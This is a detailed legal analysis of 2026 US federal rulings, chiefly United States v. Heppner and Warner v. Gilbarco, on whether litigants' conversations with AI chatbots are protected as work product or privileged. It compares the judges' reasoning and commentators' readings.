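Heppner's lawyers also claimed work product protection for the 31 documents. This looked like the stronger of their two claims, because he wrote the reports about how to defend himself when he knew he was the target of a criminal investigation. According to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections*, which draws on the hearing transcript, the defense argued that material a client prepares for his lawyers before an indictment deserves protection even if the lawyers did not ask for it.

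Rakoff rejected the work product claim in the last part of his memorandum. He assumed for the sake of argument that Heppner had prepared the reports in anticipation of litigation, but denied protection for two reasons. No lawyer had written the reports or asked for them, and when Heppner made them they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

Judge Rakoff only assumed that Heppner was anticipating litigation, though Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) describes him as having accepted it. *Heppner* is therefore not authority that a subpoena and target status are enough to show anticipation of litigation.

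Both of Rakoff's reasons rest on the view that the work product doctrine protects lawyers' thinking. His test for papers in a client's possession, taken from a 1992 Second Circuit decision, was whether there was a "real, rather than speculative" concern that disclosure would expose the thought processes of the client's lawyer. Heppner's own ideas about his defense do not count under that test, however carefully he worked them out.

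### What the defense conceded

Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Heppner's lead lawyer at the hearing, Benjamin O'Neil, conceded that his client had prepared the documents "of his own volition". Rakoff concluded that Heppner had not acted as his lawyers' agent. The only remaining question was about strategy.

The defense also conceded that the reports did not "reflect" the lawyers' strategy at the time Heppner created them, though they did "affect" it going forward. Rakoff relied on this distinction. A client's report is still a record of the client's thinking even if it gives his lawyer a new idea.

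The distinction is easy to apply, and it stops lawyers from protecting a document by adopting some of its ideas later. But it can expose a defense strategy. Suppose one of the reports proposed blaming GWG's auditors, and the lawyers adopted that theory a month later. A prosecutor who read the report before trial would learn what the defense planned to argue, much as he would from the lawyers' own memorandum. The 1992 test is whether disclosure would expose counsel's thinking, and it would be natural to judge that as of the date of disclosure. Rakoff looked instead at the date of creation, and because of the concession he had little reason to consider the alternative.

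The concession also fits badly with the defense's claim that the documents contained information from the lawyers. If Heppner had typed in his lawyers' opinion of the government's weakest charge, that passage would have reflected their thinking. Law360 reports that O'Neil raised the point while arguing for work product protection, and that prosecutor Alexandra Rothman answered that the documents did not reflect the defense team's legal strategy. Perhaps the lawyers had given Heppner mostly facts. Otherwise, O'Neil could have asked Rakoff to read the documents privately and protect particular passages, but the memorandum records no such request.

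The defense said that the documents were used to affect the lawyers' strategy. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) misreports this concession, writing that they were not used to "affect" it. The ruling is therefore harsher than that summary suggests, because Rakoff denied protection to documents that, by the defense's account, had helped shape the defense.

### Rule 16(b)(2)(A) and the search warrant

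One of the two authorities the defense relied on at the hearing was Rule 16(b)(2)(A) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the exemption for documents made during the investigation or defense of a case. Its wording suits Heppner well because it lists documents made by the defendant separately from those made by his attorney or agent, and it does not require a lawyer to have asked for them.

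Rakoff held that the rule was "inapplicable on its face". It limits only what a defendant must produce in pretrial discovery, and prosecutors had never requested the reports from Heppner that way. FBI agents had taken them from his home under a search warrant whose validity his lawyers did not challenge.

This reading of the rule is hard to fault, but the result is odd. If the agents had overlooked the reports and prosecutors had later requested them in discovery, Heppner could have refused, no matter what need the prosecutors showed. Because the agents found the reports, the rule did not protect them. The difference is not entirely arbitrary, because a warrant requires a judge to find probable cause and a discovery request does not. But probable cause to search a house for evidence of fraud is not a reason to read the owner's plans for his trial.

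Even if Rule 16 did not apply to a seizure, the defense could still use it as evidence that the people who wrote the criminal rules considered a defendant's own preparation worth protecting. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) notes that defense counsel made some attempt to present the reports as Heppner's own work product under the rule, and that Rakoff ruled only on attorney work product. His memorandum does not discuss this argument. It would probably not have persuaded him, because the rule's exemption may have less to do with work product than with reluctance to make defendants help convict themselves.

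### Shih v. Petal Card

Heppner also relied on *Shih v. Petal Card, Inc* (Moses, 2021), a civil case from the same district. Cassandra Shih claimed that she had formed an oral joint venture with a man who later founded Petal with someone else and excluded her. She withheld more than 1,000 communications with Lane Kauder, whom she later married, and the defendants asked the court to order her to produce them. According to Rakoff, Magistrate Judge Moses protected communications that Shih had prepared for the litigation, whether or not Kauder was acting as Shih's lawyer at the time and without proof that another attorney had directed the work.

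Rakoff describes Kauder as "then her lawyer". According to Midpage's case summary, *Shih v. Petal Card, Inc* (2021), Kauder was a law student who later joined the New York bar and eventually became Shih's consulting counsel. If the protected messages date from his student years, two non-lawyers exchanged them about a lawsuit one of them expected to bring, which would be closer to Heppner's situation than a reader of the memorandum would guess.

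Rakoff "respectfully" disagreed with Moses. In his view, protecting material no attorney had prepared or requested undermines the purpose of the doctrine, which is to give lawyers a private space to develop theories and strategy. He took that description of the purpose from a case Moses had cited.

*Shih* was a civil case, so Moses was applying Rule 26(b)(3), which expressly covers documents that a party prepares. Rakoff could simply have replied that the civil rule does not govern papers seized in a criminal investigation. Instead he rejected her holding and did not mention Rule 26(b)(3) in his memorandum. As a result, an opponent in an ordinary civil suit can now cite *Heppner* against anyone who prepared for the case without a lawyer's request, even though the civil rule seems to settle the matter in that person's favor.

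An earlier decision by Judge Gorenstein, described by the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz (2015), supported Moses's reading. He ruled that documents from an investigation were protected even though no attorney had directed it. He acknowledged that people commonly describe the doctrine as a private zone for lawyers, but held that an attorney's direction "is not in fact necessary". He relied mainly on the text of the civil rule and the drafters' notes.

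### Felder v. Warner Bros. Discovery

Commentators also contrast *Heppner* with a ruling that another Manhattan magistrate judge, Gary Stein, made two months earlier. The two rulings conflict on work product, but less than Morgan Lewis suggests when it writes that Stein reached "precisely the opposite conclusion."

Matthew Felder was suing Warner Bros. Discovery and wanted documents from its internal investigation into alleged harassment at an event the company had sponsored. The company had blacked out the mental impressions of investigators who were not lawyers, and Felder argued that only an attorney's impressions could be protected. Stein rejected this argument in an order of December 15, 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Select Up to 20 Documents for In Camera Review, Court Orders* (2026). He relied on Rule 26(b)(3) and on earlier cases holding that the work product doctrine is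 not limited to documents that an attorney prepared or that reflect an attorney's mental processes.

However, Stein had already found that the investigators were acting at the direction of counsel. Their notes would therefore have met Rakoff's requirement that material be prepared at counsel's behest, and Rakoff accepted that the doctrine may apply to what non-lawyers produce. Stein did not have to decide how the doctrine applies when a party writes on his own initiative, as Heppner did.

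The sharper conflict is over whose thoughts the doctrine protects. Rakoff asked whether Heppner's documents reflected his lawyers' strategy, while Stein (2026) protected the investigators' own impressions in *Felder v. Warner Bros. Discovery*. Stein ruled on February 9, 2026, the day before the *Heppner* hearing. He had privately read 20 documents to check the company's claims, and he upheld those claims for 13 internal documents. In some of these, an author had mixed personal impressions and suggestions for the investigation with facts learned from witnesses. Stein approved the company's decision to hand over the facts and redact the rest.

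A judge who wanted to protect a client's own preparation could divide chatbot reports the same way. Prosecutors would get Heppner's statements about what had happened at GWG, but his assessment of possible defenses would stay private. Under Rakoff's approach, neither part was protected, because no lawyer had asked for the reports and they did not reflect counsel's strategy.

### Why the ruling does not rest on waiver

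Rakoff found that the reports were not work product, so he did not decide whether using Claude would have waived that protection. The memorandum mentions waiver only in footnote 3, which concerns attorney-client privilege.

Ogletree Deakins wrongly reports that Rakoff found a waiver of work product protection because Heppner had disclosed the material to the AI platform, as do Langan and colleagues. Debevoise correctly attributes the result to the absence of counsel's involvement, and Paul, Weiss treats waiver through an AI tool as a risk for future cases.

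Remarks at the hearing may have caused some of the confusion. Morgan Lewis quotes Rakoff as saying from the bench that Heppner had disclosed the material to AI, "which had no obligation of confidentiality". Law360 reports a similar remark directly after its account of the work product argument. In his written reasons a week later, Rakoff discussed confidentiality only in connection with attorney-client privilege.

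A finding of waiver would have needed different reasoning. Under the test that courts in the district use, which Stein applied in his February order, disclosure waives protection if it "substantially increases the opportunity for potential adversaries to obtain the information". He found that Warner Bros. Discovery had waived protection for several documents by sharing them with a client that it feared might sue. Anthropic was not Heppner's adversary. Prosecutors could have argued that its privacy policy, which allowed disclosure to the authorities, made it easier for them to get the reports. But they found the reports in his house, and a general right to disclose data does not show that Anthropic was likely to send them his conversations.

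The mistake matters when preparing a case, because a service with stricter terms might have solved a waiver problem. Ogletree Deakins writes that Rakoff acknowledged the outcome might differ with an enterprise-grade tool, but his memorandum does not discuss such tools. Under his work product reasoning, the type of tool makes no difference. If Heppner had written the same reports by hand and kept them in a drawer, they would still not have been work product, because no lawyer had asked for them, but he would have had a much better claim that they were privileged notes for his lawyers.

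### Who can create work product

This part of the decision surprised lawyers who specialize in privilege. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that Rule 26(b)(3) covers documents prepared by a party and comments, "That's about as clear as a rule can be." Morgan Lewis notes that the ruling differs from recent civil cases, which have consistently protected a party's own material.

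There is also a policy objection. In *Hickman*, Murphy worried that lawyers would stop writing things down if their opponents could read them, and a client has the same reason to stop. Rakoff would presumably answer that a defendant with lawyers can speak to them in confidence, so he does not need separate protection for work he does alone. That answer is fair for a defendant who knows the rule, but Heppner could not have known it, since Rakoff himself described the question as apparently new nationwide.

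Rakoff replied mainly with Second Circuit decisions, which he has to follow. The phrase "by or at the behest of counsel" comes from a 2003 decision about grand jury subpoenas. The Second Circuit's *In Re Grand Jury Subpoena Dated July 6, 2005* repeats it and places a heavy burden on whoever claims the protection. In the 1992 decision, the court wrote that the doctrine "generally does not shield from discovery documents" that neither the attorneys nor their agents prepared. Rakoff cited several other Second Circuit decisions that explain work product as protection for lawyers' mental processes.

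These decisions support him, but they do not settle the question. The court said "generally", which leaves room for exceptions. Some of these statements were also about papers that a lawyer held but had not prepared. Protecting such papers automatically would let clients hide old business records by giving them to their lawyers, but Heppner wrote his reports about the expected charges, after the investigation had begun.

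The closest case Rakoff cited is *Bice v. Robb* (2013), in which the Second Circuit refused to protect documents that were not the work of someone acting as the plaintiffs' attorney. *Bice* was a civil case, so it supports his ruling against the argument based on Rule 26(b)(3). But the court decided it by summary order, and its summary orders have no precedential effect.

The ruling is easiest to defend as a decision about criminal cases. No civil rule governed the seized reports, and the Second Circuit has for decades described the judge-made doctrine in terms of lawyers. Kemp, in *The First Federal AI Privilege Ruling Gets the Right Result*, sharply criticizes Rakoff's reasoning on confidentiality but regards his holdings as uncontroversial. That seems too generous to Rakoff's disagreement with *Shih*. A civil judge who follows Rakoff on that point has to explain why the words "by or for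 another party" do not have their apparent meaning.

### The trial and the planned appeal

Rakoff's ruling let prosecutors read the reports, but using them at trial was still risky. O'Neil warned at the February hearing that his firm could become a witness if the government introduced them. The documents contained information from Quinn Emanuel, so a dispute over a statement's source might require testimony from Heppner's lawyers. A lawyer ordinarily cannot be both advocate and witness in the same trial. Rakoff told O'Neil that he had "put the government on notice", and suggested that turning defense counsel into a witness partway through would risk a mistrial.

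The trial had been set for April 6, 2026, but started later that month. According to Law360's case-tracking page, *USA v. Heppner*, the defense told the jury on April 21 that Heppner was a fall guy. The next day, a childhood friend of Heppner testified that he had fabricated emails and signed false documents about his role at what prosecutors called a shell company. On May 7, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud* that the jury had convicted Heppner of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy to commit both, and false statements to auditors.

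The prosecutors' announcement does not mention Claude. It describes a fabricated $141 million debt, backdated documents and board minutes that Heppner falsified before they went to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Little Apple Post (2026), a Kansas news site, wrote that Rakoff's ruling prevented Heppner from using privilege to keep the 31 documents from the jury. That does not mean the jury saw them. Prosecutors had so much other evidence that they had little reason to risk a mistrial by using them.

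Heppner faces up to 20 years in prison on each count except conspiracy, which carries up to five. Kelly reports that court records cited a "complete breakdown in communications" with Quinn Emanuel. Heppner's new lawyers are Alexandra Shapiro and Jonathan Bach. A federal defendant ordinarily cannot appeal until he is sentenced, so the postponement of Heppner's sentencing delays any review of Rakoff's ruling.

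The Second Circuit reviews work product rulings for abuse of discretion, and a judge who applies the wrong legal principle has abused his discretion. Heppner could argue that Rakoff did so by requiring a lawyer's involvement. But an error that did not affect the verdict is not a reason to overturn it. If the jury never saw the reports, Heppner would need to show that prosecutors gained something else from reading them, such as a preview of his defense. His new lawyers may prefer other arguments, including one that "particularly intrigued" Rakoff in February, that the government brought the auditor charge too late.

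## Warner v. Gilbarco: why a self-represented plaintiff kept her ChatGPT materials

Sohyon Warner had lawyers when she sued her former employer, Gilbarco, and its parent company, Vontier, on September 6, 2024. She alleged retaliation, as well as discrimination based on her race, ethnicity, national origin and gender. In July 2025 her lawyers asked to withdraw, citing a "material breakdown" in communication and trust, and the court released them on August 6. She then represented herself, except at her deposition (sworn questioning before trial), where a lawyer appeared for her. U.S. District Judge Gershwin Drain of the Eastern District of Michigan gave this history in a December 2025 order in *Warner v. Gilbarco*.

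Later accounts often simplify the history of Warner's legal representation. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI Generated Materials Warrant Work Product Protection* describes her as pro se from the day she sued, and *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* wrongly reports that she filed the motion to remove her lawyers. This matters when comparing her with Heppner, who had lawyers, because she also had them for the first 11 months of her lawsuit.

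Drain did not relax the rules for Warner after her lawyers left. He refused to let her add seven claims, including disability and age discrimination, because she knew or should have known the underlying facts when she first sued. She blamed her former lawyers for leaving the claims out, but Drain answered that litigants are bound by the choices of the lawyers they pick. He did let her bring back Vontier, which both sides had agreed to drop from the case in March 2025.

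### The demand for everything about her use of AI

The two sides were already fighting over AI in the fall of 2025. Warner wanted coworkers' personnel files to compare their treatment with her own, and the defendants hesitated to hand over some records because they feared she would upload them to an AI platform. On October 30, Patti amended the protective order to bar both sides from uploading documents marked confidential to any AI platform. Berman (2025), in *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)*, thought the ban was very likely justified on these facts but too broad a model for other cases, since legal research services such as Westlaw keep uploaded documents confidential. He also noted that AI hallucinations had appeared in the case.

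The defendants then sought information about Warner's own use of AI. She had answered their written requests on October 23, and their lawyer questioned her about AI at her deposition on November 25. On December 23 they asked Patti to order her to produce "all documents and information concerning her use of third-party AI tools" in the lawsuit. Read literally, the request would cover every prompt and output, including early drafts of arguments she had filed and of arguments she had decided not to make. Warner objected, claiming attorney-client privilege and work product protection and describing ChatGPT as a "drafting tool". The defendants asked Patti to overrule her objections or at least make her list the withheld items in a privilege log within seven days.

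Patti considered this motion together with one from Warner, who wanted him to penalize the defendants for withholding documents. He heard both sides on February 5, 2026, and issued a 14-page order five days later. He denied Warner's motion in full. He also refused to make her produce anything about her use of AI, for five reasons, which he gave in this order:

1. The defendants had filed their motion after discovery closed.
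2. The materials were not discoverable under Rule 26(b)(3)(A), which ordinarily shields what another party prepares for litigation.
3. The materials were irrelevant or, if marginally relevant, not proportional to the needs of the case.
4. Even if they were discoverable, they were work product, which a pro se litigant may claim.
5. Warner had not waived that protection by using ChatGPT.

### A motion filed 18 days late

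Discovery had closed on December 5. By then the defendants had held Warner's written answers for six weeks and had questioned her under oath. The scheduling order warned that the court would not order discovery after the cutoff. Patti found no good cause for the delay, because the defendants had neither asked for more time nor shown that they could not have filed sooner. He denied the motion as untimely and discussed AI only as an alternative ground, which he introduced with the word "Alternatively".

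But he did not treat the deadline as absolute. In the same late motion, the defendants also sought releases for Warner's medical records, and Patti granted that part under his general authority to manage the case, giving her two days to sign releases for two therapists and a doctor. He could presumably have excused the delay for the AI materials too, if he had thought the defendants should have them. His other four reasons explain why he thought they should not, so those reasons probably mattered more to him than their place in the order suggests.

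### A party's own preparation

Patti began his discussion of the AI materials by quoting Rule 26(b)(3)(A) with added emphasis. Paul, Weiss read him as giving independent weight to the word "party". On this reading, the rule covered Warner's materials even without a lawyer's involvement, because she was a party and had prepared them for a lawsuit already under way.

Patti's fourth reason was that even if the information were discoverable, Warner could claim work product protection for it. This repeats his second reason, since Rule 26(b)(3) is the work product rule, but this time he added precedent. In *Anderson v. Furst*, a 2019 case from the same court, he had written that a pro se plaintiff "has a right to assert work product protection". He also cited a 2013 order by another magistrate judge in the district. Both cases are older than ChatGPT, and he applied them without adjusting for it.

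The precedents leave some doubt about how far the ruling extends. A client with lawyers would also be protected when working alone if Warner won because she was a party, but might not be if she won because she was doing a lawyer's job. Paul, Weiss sees no suggestion that her pro se status affected the analysis, which goes a little too far because Patti chose a precedent about pro se litigants. Still, he put the rule first, and its text does not distinguish between parties with and without lawyers.

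### Relevance and the footnote on confidential files

A party in a federal civil suit can demand only material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. Warner's lawsuit was about how Gilbarco had treated her at work, and her later attempts to draft a brief with ChatGPT would rarely help anyone decide that.

There could be exceptions. If Warner had told ChatGPT that she lost her job for reasons unrelated to race, Gilbarco would have had an obvious interest in the exchange. Patti did not discuss that possibility, and the defendants had no evidence of such a chat. They had also been able to question Warner about the facts.

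In a footnote to his relevance ruling, Patti noted that the defendants had no evidence that Warner had uploaded confidential documents to an AI platform. An upload that breached the protective order might have been another reason to look at her AI use. Patti had read the highlighted parts of her deposition and found "an inordinate amount of questioning" about AI but no sign of a prohibited upload. He told the defendants that their preoccupation with her use of AI "needs to abate".

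In the footnote, Patti found only that the defendants had no evidence against Warner, which does not clear her. With some evidence of an upload, they could have made a narrower and more reasonable request, such as for the name of the tool and a list of the files. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, a later employment case, the court required a pro se plaintiff to name any AI tool used with confidential information, but accepted that Rule 26(b)(3) can protect a litigant's own preparation.

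Above the Law's *The Heppner And Warner Rulings*, by the lawyer Stephen Embry, argues that Patti should have stopped at relevance. Embry describes relevance as the start of the court's analysis, but this description overlooks the missed deadline and the ruling under Rule 26(b)(3)(A). His advice is still sound in one respect, because the court could have denied the request on relevance alone without deciding what kind of thing ChatGPT is.

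### "Tools, not persons"

The defendants argued that Warner had waived work product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti applied the ordinary rule that a party waives this protection only by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to let an adversary obtain it. He added that ChatGPT and its competitors are "tools, not persons", though he acknowledged that people may administer them in the background.

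The result did not depend on that sentence, although lawyers quote it more than anything else in the order. Even if ChatGPT were a person, or the relevant third party were OpenAI, the company that runs it, Warner would have kept her protection unless OpenAI was likely to give her conversations to Gilbarco. The defendants evidently did not show that this was likely.

Embry doubts the reasoning because the law already treats many non-human entities as people. The objection is weak when applied to ChatGPT, which has no legal personality, but good when applied to OpenAI, a company whose computers receive the user's prompts. By mentioning administrators, Patti acknowledged that people at the provider might have access. He did not explain why this made no difference, but the waiver rule he had just quoted explains it well enough.

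Embry also criticizes Patti for concluding without analysis that the materials were unlikely to reach Gilbarco. Patti did not look at OpenAI's terms or ask whether it trained its models on Warner's conversations. This omission would have been serious if the question had been attorney-client privilege, which depends on confidentiality, but it matters less for work product. Terms that let a provider give data to the authorities do little to help a private employer obtain it, and the chance that a model would repeat Warner's draft to someone at Gilbarco was remote. The omission would have been harder to excuse if Warner's opponent had been a government agency.

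On a narrow reading, the sentence means that using a tool does not waive work product protection, because the tool is not an adversary and will not pass the text to one. On a broad reading, it means that putting text into a tool is not disclosure at all, which would also help people who claim attorney-client privilege. *Same Week, Different Frameworks* (Loring, Lee and Ryan, 2026) takes the broad reading and calls the holding categorical. The narrow reading fits the order better, because Patti was answering an argument about waiver of work product and had just quoted two cases saying that disclosure to a third party usually waives attorney-client privilege.

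### Words taken from Warner's brief

Much of the strongest language in the order comes from Warner. Patti quoted a long passage from her response to the motion, in which she called the request a "fishing expedition". He also agreed with her that the defendants' theory "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment". He observed that the defendants cited no case law for the theory, only a Law360 article containing rhetorical questions.

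Commentators have often credited these words to Patti. Loring and colleagues attribute to him a version of the line about drafting environments, with an opening about "prompts and outputs" that is not in the order. Embry attributes the "fishing expedition" passage to the court and concludes that the judge had lost his temper. Patti did write the remark about the defendants' preoccupation with AI, so it is better evidence for Embry's conclusion.

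Patti made clear that he agreed with most of what he quoted from Warner's brief, as a judge may, but the quoted passages are still advocacy. Warner had written, for instance, that the defendants wanted her "thought process" and not "any existing document or evidence". Embry objects that if this were right, much of the document production he has done over the years was unnecessary. A stored conversation with ChatGPT is obviously a document, and Warner did not need to deny that to withhold her chats, because work product protection exists for documents that contain a party's thinking.

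Her description also leaves out facts. A long conversation about a lawsuit is likely to include dates, names and accounts of meetings as well as ideas about strategy. Patti did not have to separate the facts from the strategy, because the defendants had asked for everything and had not shown a substantial need for the facts.

### The employer's investigation reports

Warner had made a similar request of Gilbarco, whose privilege log listed a December 2022 internal investigation report by a compliance investigator and another from March 2023 by compliance counsel. She asked for everything in the two reports that was not privileged and suggested that Patti read them privately, which he did.

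He protected both reports in full, as work product and under attorney-client privilege. He found that the investigators had prepared them in anticipation of litigation and not as routine business, although Warner did not sue until 18 months after the later one. He also denied her the factual accounts in the reports. After questioning defense counsel at length, he was satisfied that no witness had given in-house counsel a written, recorded or word-for-word statement. He reasoned that a lawyer's interview notes are protected too, because they reflect the lawyer's thinking.

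Warner could also have learned the facts by deposing the people the investigators had interviewed. She had all their names but never deposed any of them, saying she was waiting for documents. Patti replied that documents help in a deposition but are not essential. The defendants, by contrast, had questioned Warner under oath.

At the end of the order, Patti remarked that each side wanted to see the other's thought processes while shielding its own, and that he would not order either side to produce them. This even treatment is perhaps the best argument for the result. Gilbarco's staff had investigated the dispute and written up their conclusions, and Warner could not see them. Warner had only a chatbot to help her, and it would be odd if Gilbarco could read her notes.

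Patti reached the same result for both sides, but he had less information about Warner's materials than about Gilbarco's. For each of Gilbarco's reports, he had a log entry, a sworn declaration and the full text. For Warner's materials, he had only parts of her deposition and the two sides' arguments, and he did not make her prepare a log. Nobody outside her side of the case knows how many conversations there were or what she asked. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on chats that mix trial preparation with other things, such as one that starts with stress at work and turns into a question about suing.

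Patti seems to have given Warner little of the leeway that Embry suggests judges often give pro se litigants. He denied all of her requests for sanctions, warned her about filing unauthorized notices, and wrote that minimal cooperation from her could have avoided the dispute over medical releases.

### How much weight the order carries

Patti's ruling on AI takes up about three pages of an order that mostly concerns other disputes between the same parties. None of the cases he cited on work product involved a chatbot. He also incorporated the reasons he had given aloud at the February 5 hearing, so the written order does not include all of them.

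The judge in Warner had already denied the motion as untimely, so he did not need to decide anything about AI. American courts generally treat an alternative ground as part of the decision, unlike dictum such as Rakoff's remark about counsel's direction. But a judge who has another reason for the result has less cause to test each step. The opinion reflects this, since its two work product rulings overlap and it has only one sentence on what ChatGPT is. HaystackID's *Protecting Privilege and Work Product in Discovery After Heppner and Warner* is more careful than most commentary because it lists untimeliness first among the grounds and describes the procedural context as distinct.

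McGuireWoods notes that Patti also left attorney-client privilege undecided. Warner had raised it and the defendants had asked him to reject it, but work product protection was enough to resolve the motion. Embry finds it unclear how someone without a lawyer could claim the privilege. Warner probably could not claim it for most of her chats, but she had lawyers until August 2025 and another at her deposition, so a chat in which she repeated their advice could have raised a real question about whether the privilege applied.

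If neither side objected to the order within the 14 days allowed, both generally lost the right to challenge it on appeal. There is no public report of an objection, or of any later ruling on Warner's AI materials. In June 2026 the legal research site Midpage listed no later history for *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). Drain does not appear to have endorsed or rejected Patti's reasoning.

### Exchanging the facts

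To compare the two rulings, the table applies each judge's reasoning to the other's case. It leaves out timeliness and relevance because Warner would probably have won on those two grounds before almost any judge, and a discovery deadline would not have helped Heppner, since prosecutors already had his documents.

| Question | Patti's reasoning applied to Heppner's 31 documents | Rakoff's reasoning applied to Warner's ChatGPT materials |
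|---|---|---|
| Are they covered by attorney-client privilege? | Undecided | No, because ChatGPT is not an attorney |
| Does a party's own work count? | Yes in a civil suit; uncertain in a criminal case | No, unless a pro se litigant counts as her own counsel |
| Is the AI platform a third party? | No, it is a tool | Yes, although Rakoff decided this only for privilege |
| Did using AI waive work product protection? | Probably not | Undecided |

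Patti's approach would have helped Heppner, but less than it first seems, because Patti started from a civil rule and Heppner was a criminal defendant. Paul, Weiss cite *United States v. Jimenez*, a 2017 decision in which a federal court in Alabama expressly refused to let a criminal defendant rely on Rule 26(b)(3)(A). Heppner would have needed a judge willing to read the older, judge-made doctrine as generously as Patti read the rule. He would also have had a harder argument on waiver than Warner did, because his opponent was the government and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities.

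Suppose a bondholder who had lost money on GWG sued Heppner in a federal court in Michigan and demanded the same 31 documents that prosecutors already have. Rule 26(b)(3) would apply. If Heppner had prepared the documents because he expected litigation over GWG, a judge who followed Patti would protect them even though his lawyers had not asked for them. The bondholder would have no search warrant and would have to show substantial need to get even the facts in them.

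Warner would have had more trouble under Rakoff's approach. He required that material be prepared "by or at the behest of counsel," which, read literally, would deny work product protection to every pro se litigant. Loring and colleagues avoid this result by treating Warner as her own counsel. Her drafts would then reflect counsel's strategy by definition, and Rakoff's concern for a private space to develop a case would apply to her as much as to any lawyer. Rakoff might well have agreed, but the question did not arise because Heppner had lawyers.

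Treating Warner as her own lawyer would not have protected everything. The defendants' request covered her use of AI during the whole lawsuit. If she had used ChatGPT in June 2025 to develop a theory of her case without telling her lawyers, she would have been in nearly the same position as Heppner, and Rakoff's reasoning would leave that conversation unprotected. A similar conversation in September, after the lawyers had left, would be protected. The dates of her conversations are not public, so it is unclear whether this would have mattered in practice. But it is hard to see why losing a lawyer should give a person's notes more protection. Patti's reading of the rule avoids this problem because Warner was a party on both dates.

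### Whether the two rulings conflict

Summaries published soon after the rulings, such as Mondaq's *Federal Courts Split on Privileged Status of AI Generated Documents*, generally report that the two courts reached opposite conclusions, which is true only of work product. The courts do not conflict on attorney-client privilege, because only Rakoff decided that question.

Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) is only partly right to attribute the different results to different doctrines. Rakoff dealt with attorney-client privilege first and at greater length, but he also rejected a claim of work-product protection, which Patti upheld.

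Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* argues that both courts applied the same principles to different facts. The facts did differ. Heppner had lawyers and Warner had none, and Heppner's case was criminal, so the civil discovery rules did not govern it. Embry also thinks the rulings can be reconciled, mainly because Heppner chose to work without the lawyers he already had. A judge could accept both outcomes by holding that a self-represented person does the work of counsel and that a represented client acting alone does not.

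Loring and colleagues agree that both judges may have been right on their own facts, but think their reasoning is incompatible. They argue that a chatbot cannot be both a third party that destroys confidentiality in New York and a mere tool in Michigan. They expect appeals courts will have to choose between the two approaches, and think a disagreement between the Second and Sixth Circuits could bring the question to the Supreme Court.

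Part of their case rests on a misreading of *Heppner*. Rakoff found no work product to waive, but they write that he found a waiver of both protections and so confused two rules that Patti kept apart. Of the two judges, only Patti ruled on the effect of giving protected work product to an AI provider.

Rakoff and Patti disagree most clearly about whether a party's own work is protected as work product. Perkins Coie's claim that the judges applied the same principles is hard to reconcile with Rakoff's rejection of *Shih*, a civil case. If Rakoff had limited his reasoning to criminal cases, he and Patti could both have been right. But a represented party who prepares alone for a civil suit would get work-product protection under Patti's reasoning and not under Rakoff's. For civil cases, Patti's reasoning is stronger because the text of the rule supports it.

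Rakoff and Patti disagree about whether an AI chatbot is a third party, but this has not yet led to different results on the same question. Rakoff treated Claude and Anthropic as third parties when deciding whether a conversation was confidential enough for attorney-client privilege, while Patti called ChatGPT a tool when deciding whether work product was likely to reach an opponent. A judge could hold that OpenAI is a third party and still agree with Patti's result, because disclosure to a third party is not enough to waive work-product protection.

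Suppose that in June 2025 Warner had pasted an email from her lawyers into ChatGPT and asked what it meant. A court would then have to choose between the two views. Under Rakoff's third footnote, she would have waived the privilege by sharing the advice with an outsider. If "tools, not persons" applies to privilege as well as work product, she would not have waived it, because ChatGPT would not count as an outsider.

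## Morgan, Assini and Tate Group: civil courts that protected AI-assisted preparation

Neither Rakoff nor Patti discussed the other's case, but later judges could read both rulings. In three civil cases between March 30 and June 4, 2026, judges sided with Patti on work product. Two of the cases involved people without lawyers. In the third, from Texas, a businessman whose company had lawyers used ChatGPT on his own, much as Heppner had used Claude.

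### Morgan v. V2X: a dispute over the name of a tool

Archie Morgan, who describes himself as a qualified Black American manager, sued his former employer in federal court in Colorado without a lawyer. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, he alleges that the company subjected him to a hostile work environment and fired him because of his race and national origin, and because he had opposed sexual harassment and acted as a whistleblower. V2X says it dismissed him for legitimate reasons, after a workplace complaint against him and an investigation involving more than 30 witnesses.

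The dispute about AI grew out of one about an insurance policy. Morgan complained that V2X was four months late in giving him the policy and was withholding it until he named his AI tool and accepted limits on using it. He thought this especially unfair because V2X's law firm would keep its own proprietary AI. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell struck his motion because he had not followed her procedure for discovery disputes, but scheduled a hearing anyway. V2X then produced the policy, and on the morning of the hearing both sides asked her to cancel it.

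That left V2X's own motion, which asked for new terms on AI in the protective order and for the name of Morgan's tool. V2X said it needed the name to check whether the tool adequately protected V2X's confidential information. Morgan was willing to accept new terms but not V2X's wording. He refused to name the tool, arguing that a litigant's choice of software is itself work product.

V2X did not ask for Morgan's prompts or outputs, so their discoverability was not directly at issue, as Reed Smith lawyer Lanphear points out. Morgan lost on the one thing V2X had asked him to reveal, so much of what Dominguez Braswell wrote about work product was arguably unnecessary to her decision. Other judges have relied on her reasoning anyway. According to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, the court in *Tym v. Cerno* adopted it "at this time and for this case only."

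### How the judge read Rule 26(b)(3)

The Tenth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Colorado, has not decided whether Rule 26(b)(3) covers pro se litigants. Dominguez Braswell started from the rule's text, which protects what a "party" prepares for litigation. Citing a law review article by Gundlach and Smith, she read this to include material a person creates before hiring a lawyer, or without ever hiring one. She found support in the 1970 drafting history and earlier decisions that allowed pro se litigants to claim the protection, including Patti's in *Anderson v. Furst*.

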